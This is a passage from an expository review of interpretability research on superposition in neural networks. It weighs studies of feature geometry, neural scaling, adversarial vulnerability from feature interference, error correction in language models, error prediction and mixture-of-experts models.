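Random directions had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 published matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of one language model. All were further from the minimum than random directions, with ratios between 1.0055 and 1.2018. For ten layers, the researchers also trained autoencoders on a copy of the model with random weights, and the ratios fell to between 1.0038 and 1.0065. The excess in the trained model therefore comes mainly from what it learned, not from fitting an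 autoencoder.

Learned structure thus shows up as a departure from minimal overlap, which agrees with the clusters and uneven spread that Li and colleagues found. The near-minimal total overlap in the large toy networks is therefore weaker evidence of learned structure, since random directions would also come close to the minimum. However, the ratio can't be used to identify shapes. A layer made up entirely of perfect pentagons would have a ratio of exactly 1, because every feature would have leverage 2/5.

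### Looking for the toy-model shapes

None of these studies found unrelated features forming a regular polygon or polyhedron in a few dimensions of a trained language model. Prieto and colleagues contrast the circles and clusters that researchers have found with the "local regular polytope structure" of the toy models. Training arranges features in structured ways in language models too, but so far not in the particular shapes seen in toy models.

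The weekdays come closest to the polygons that form in small networks. Engels and colleagues describe the days as lying at the corners of a heptagon and the months at the corners of a dodecagon. Gupta and colleagues measured 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, which is near the 51 degrees of a regular heptagon. Small networks can also form polygons with up to eight corners when only one feature is active at a time, as when a single word names a weekday. But repulsion between features wouldn't put the days in calendar order. A two-dimensional plot also doesn't show that the days share only two dimensions, because seven points can span up to six dimensions.

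Failing to find the toy-model shapes in language models is not strong evidence against superposition. Toy networks with thousands of features lacked these shapes but still stored more features than they had dimensions. Autoencoders could also miss the shapes. A pentagon is recognizable only if all five directions are accurate, and in tests with known features, most autoencoders recovered few of the true directions.

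## Predictions of superposition tested on trained models

The number of features counted in a network depends on the method used to find them. Researchers can also test for superposition by predicting other properties a network should have if its features share dimensions, then checking for them. These tests need only a few known features, but a positive result supports superposition only if it would be unlikely without superposition.

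### Loss and width

As language models grow, their loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that interference explains part of this curve. When a layer with m dimensions stores far more than m features, the average squared overlap between the features' directions is at least about 1/m. The squared errors from interference also shrink in proportion to 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the loss.

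Without superposition, the loss should fall differently as the network widens. If a network gives its m dimensions to the m most common features and drops the rest, the loss depends on how common the dropped features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13 percent.

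Liu and colleagues tested both cases in the ReLU output model with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions. They controlled the degree of superposition by changing the training procedure to either push every feature direction towards length 1 or shrink the weights. With strong superposition, the loss fell as a power of the width for three very different distributions of feature frequency, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The loss followed a power law under weak superposition only if the feature frequencies also followed one.

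For language models, they treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature. As the feature directions, they used the vectors with which the output layer scores each token. They measured models from four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses on four text datasets with

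L = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ is the part that does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The best fit was a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Published results for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

The exponent is better evidence than the overlaps, since random vectors would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The exponent could have been very different. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so a model that dropped the rare tokens would improve very slowly with width.

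An exponent near 1 has other possible explanations. The wider models in these families are generally deeper too, and Liu and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They suppose that the depth-dependent part of the loss falls at a similar rate. An earlier theory predicts 1/m scaling without superposition. If many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, averaging them divides the squared error by their number. Liu and colleagues respond that this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Varying the width of a language model at a fixed depth would be a sharper test. The existing test also covers only the output layer, where the number of tokens is a design choice, and not the features a model learns in earlier layers.

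### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Superposition could make this possible by letting many small false signals add up. If one feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 400 others, an attacker who raises each of those 400 features by 0.02 creates a false signal of 400 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.8, almost as much as if the first feature were fully active. Ordinary inputs activate too few features at once to do this often.

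In the ReLU output model, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve it. One is that images contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice.

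*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a synthetic task that makes the effect easier to isolate. Each input contains evidence for n classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then scores the classes. The researchers could recompute the correct answer after any change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct one did not. When m equalled n, the network learned perpendicular directions for the classes, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength tested.

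With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks worked. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly after an attack:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The network also makes some mistakes on unaltered inputs, which may be why the results for one class per dimension are below 100 percent. The number of classes cannot explain most of the drop, although each step to the right adds classes and that could make the task harder. Ten classes in five dimensions left 87.2 percent correct, while eight classes in two dimensions left only 11.1 percent.

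The mechanism also explains why an adversarial attack designed for one network often fools another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred between them. The transfer rate rose to 98 percent when correlations between the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

### Attacks on image classifiers

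Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic architecture as language models, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. Each class c has a vector w_c that reads its score from this layer. To turn a truck into a car, an attack should move the activations in the direction w_car − w_truck, which changes every other class's score in proportion to

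w_c · (w_car − w_truck).

The researchers compared this prediction with the attacks' effects on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

Some of this correlation comes from the design, because all the class scores are weighted sums of the same few numbers. In two dimensions, a step that raises "car" above "truck" can affect the other eight scores in only a limited number of ways. The correlations show that attacks follow the overlaps, but not that the overlaps make the network vulnerable.

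Another result from the study suggests that overlap in this layer is not the main cause of the vision transformer's vulnerability. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6 to 89.1 percent, so the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20 to about 15 percent. In the synthetic task, by contrast, attacks stopped working once each class had its own dimension.

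Stevinson and colleagues instead take these results as evidence that vulnerability is not just a side effect of reduced capacity. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell along with ordinary accuracy as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack stayed low throughout. They may be right, and superposition in earlier layers could still contribute to the vulnerability. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary.

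### Conflicting results on adversarial training

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, training them to resist attacks should reduce superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) confirmed this in the ReLU output model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the pair of networks compared in detail, it also halved the average interference. Factors other than the total amount of superposition also affected vulnerability, which dipped where features formed opposite pairs. The robust networks often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest.

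Gorton and Lewis also studied versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy. More robust networks had lower error for a given number of active latents. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. But activations that vary in fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not their features overlap.

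Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different result with another measure based on sparse autoencoders. They calculate each latent's share of the total activation, pᵢ, and define the effective number of features as

F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

F is 4 if four latents have equal shares, and close to 1 if one latent accounts for nearly everything. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the known degree of superposition in toy models.

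In several kinds of image classifier, adversarial training raised this measure when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, and lowered it when the task was hard or capacity was limited. Bereska and colleagues conclude that superposition does not simply cause vulnerability. But their measure depends on how evenly activity is spread across the latents, not on how much the latents' directions overlap, so a robust network could score higher without more interference. Both studies also depend on autoencoders, which recover features unreliably. The toy models show that superposition can cause adversarial examples, but how much it contributes in ordinary image classifiers is unknown.

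### Error correction in language models

In the proofs about deep circuits, interference builds up from layer to layer unless the network corrects it. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) derives a test from this. A network that corrects errors should suppress small disturbances in most directions but still respond when a feature changes. It should therefore react more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two features' directions.

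Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took activations from an early layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B, rotated them towards a chosen direction, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, a pattern researchers call an activation plateau. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which the effect crossed a threshold and the plateau ended.

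They estimated candidate feature directions from pairs of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", by averaging the differences between their activations. This gave 33 directions for concepts such as gender and wealth, natural languages and programming languages. They then turned the activations towards mixtures of two directions. Let a and b be the two parts of the mixture at the point where the plateau ends, each as a fraction of the change that its direction needs alone. The researchers fitted an exponent q such that

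a^q + b^q = 1.

For an equal mixture, q = 2 gives a = b = 0.71, so the combined change has length 1, the same as for either direction alone. At q = 2.4, a and b must both reach 0.75, and the combined change has length 1.06. An exponent above 2 therefore means that the model is less sensitive to mixtures than to single directions. The exponent also matters for superposition because, at q = 2, an m-by-m matrix describes the model's response, and such a matrix cannot single out more than m directions.

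| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active latents of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions in which activations vary most (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

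The first three rows are candidate features, and the last three are controls. The control with random texts is the strictest, because it differs from the matched prompts only in that its paired texts share no concept. Five other language models also had exponents above 2 for matched prompts. When the researchers gradually rotated the directions from matched prompts towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.

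The effect is small, since with an exponent of 2.4 an equal mixture needs a change only 6 percent larger. Poor estimates of the feature directions could explain this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the test on a two-layer toy network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The true feature directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6, similar to those in the language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values because the toy network is very different from a language model.

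The study shows that language models treat certain directions specially. It does not show that these directions outnumber the dimensions, because it tested at most a few dozen of each kind in layers with thousands of dimensions. A network without superposition could also have exponents above 2 if it applied a separate threshold to each of m perpendicular features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention another possibility, that activations normally lie near a curved surface and the model moves disturbed ones back towards it. In preliminary work, they searched for the directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

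### Predicting which combinations a model gets wrong

If interference causes errors, a model should have more trouble combining two concepts when their directions overlap. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, used this idea to predict mistakes without running the model on the combined question. For example, "birth year of the author of 1984" combines "author of 1984" with "birth year of George Orwell". They recorded the model's activations for the two simple questions and subtracted the average for similar prompts. They then calculated the overlap between the results as

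interference = largest value over i of (1/s) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|,

where s is the number of directions involved. With two directions, this is half the absolute value of their cosine similarity.

The first test of the method used small transformers trained to carry out commands made up of parts such as "jump", "left" and "twice". The models had 8 to 64 dimensions and saw between 4 and 80 percent of the possible commands in training. Every model whose overall accuracy was neither very low nor almost perfect was more likely to fail on commands with more interference between their parts.

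In their tests of language models, Lu and colleagues used only combined questions for which the model answered both simple questions correctly. When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B was −0.855. The relationship was similarly strong in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Grouping averages out much of the variation between questions, so interference predicts the result for a single question less well than it predicts the average for a group.

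The method also worked for facts in different languages. Lu and colleagues compared the activations for a fact in English with a set of directions typical of text in another language. Within each language, Llama-3.2-3B made more errors on facts whose activations overlapped more with that language's directions. The main exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers suggest that this model, whose training was largely bilingual, may represent facts directly in Chinese instead of combining a general fact with a language.

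This test is demanding because the prediction comes before the model sees the combined question. Still, overlap could predict errors without causing them. In toy models, features that often occur together tend to be perpendicular, while those that rarely do can share a direction. Overlap in a language model might therefore indicate that a combination was rare in training, and the model may fail because it saw few examples. Lu and colleagues tested for this in the small transformers and ruled it out, but doing the same for a language model would require counting combinations in its training text. Two directions can also overlap when a layer has enough dimensions for all its features, so errors caused by overlap would not prove that the model has more features than dimensions.

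### Mixture-of-experts models

One prediction from 2022 was that mixture-of-experts models should have less need for superposition than dense models. A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer's neurons into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token and leaves the others idle. In a dense layer, a neuron reserved for a rare feature requires computation on every token, although it is seldom useful. Idle experts require almost no computation, so a mixture-of-experts model can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

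Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied superposition with a version of the ReLU output model in which each expert has its own weights. They compared a dense network with 20 dimensions to networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts, all with 100 equally important features. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts stored fewer. Features in different experts cannot interfere with each other, which limits the harm from any remaining overlap. But the dense network also had the lowest loss, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

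*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) provides a more direct test in trained language models. It reports how well small groups of neurons can detect chosen concepts, much as Gurnee and colleagues did with sparse probes. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often enough for a nearly perfect score. Single neurons did much worse in dense models, but the difference between the two types of model shrank as the probes used more neurons.

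The result agrees with the prediction, but it concerns neurons, not overlap between feature directions, and a layer with some monosemantic neurons can still store other features in superposition. The router may also explain some of the difference, because it sorts tokens before they reach an expert. If many polysemantic neurons in dense models are accidents of training, more neurons would make such accidents rarer even if the dense models already had enough.
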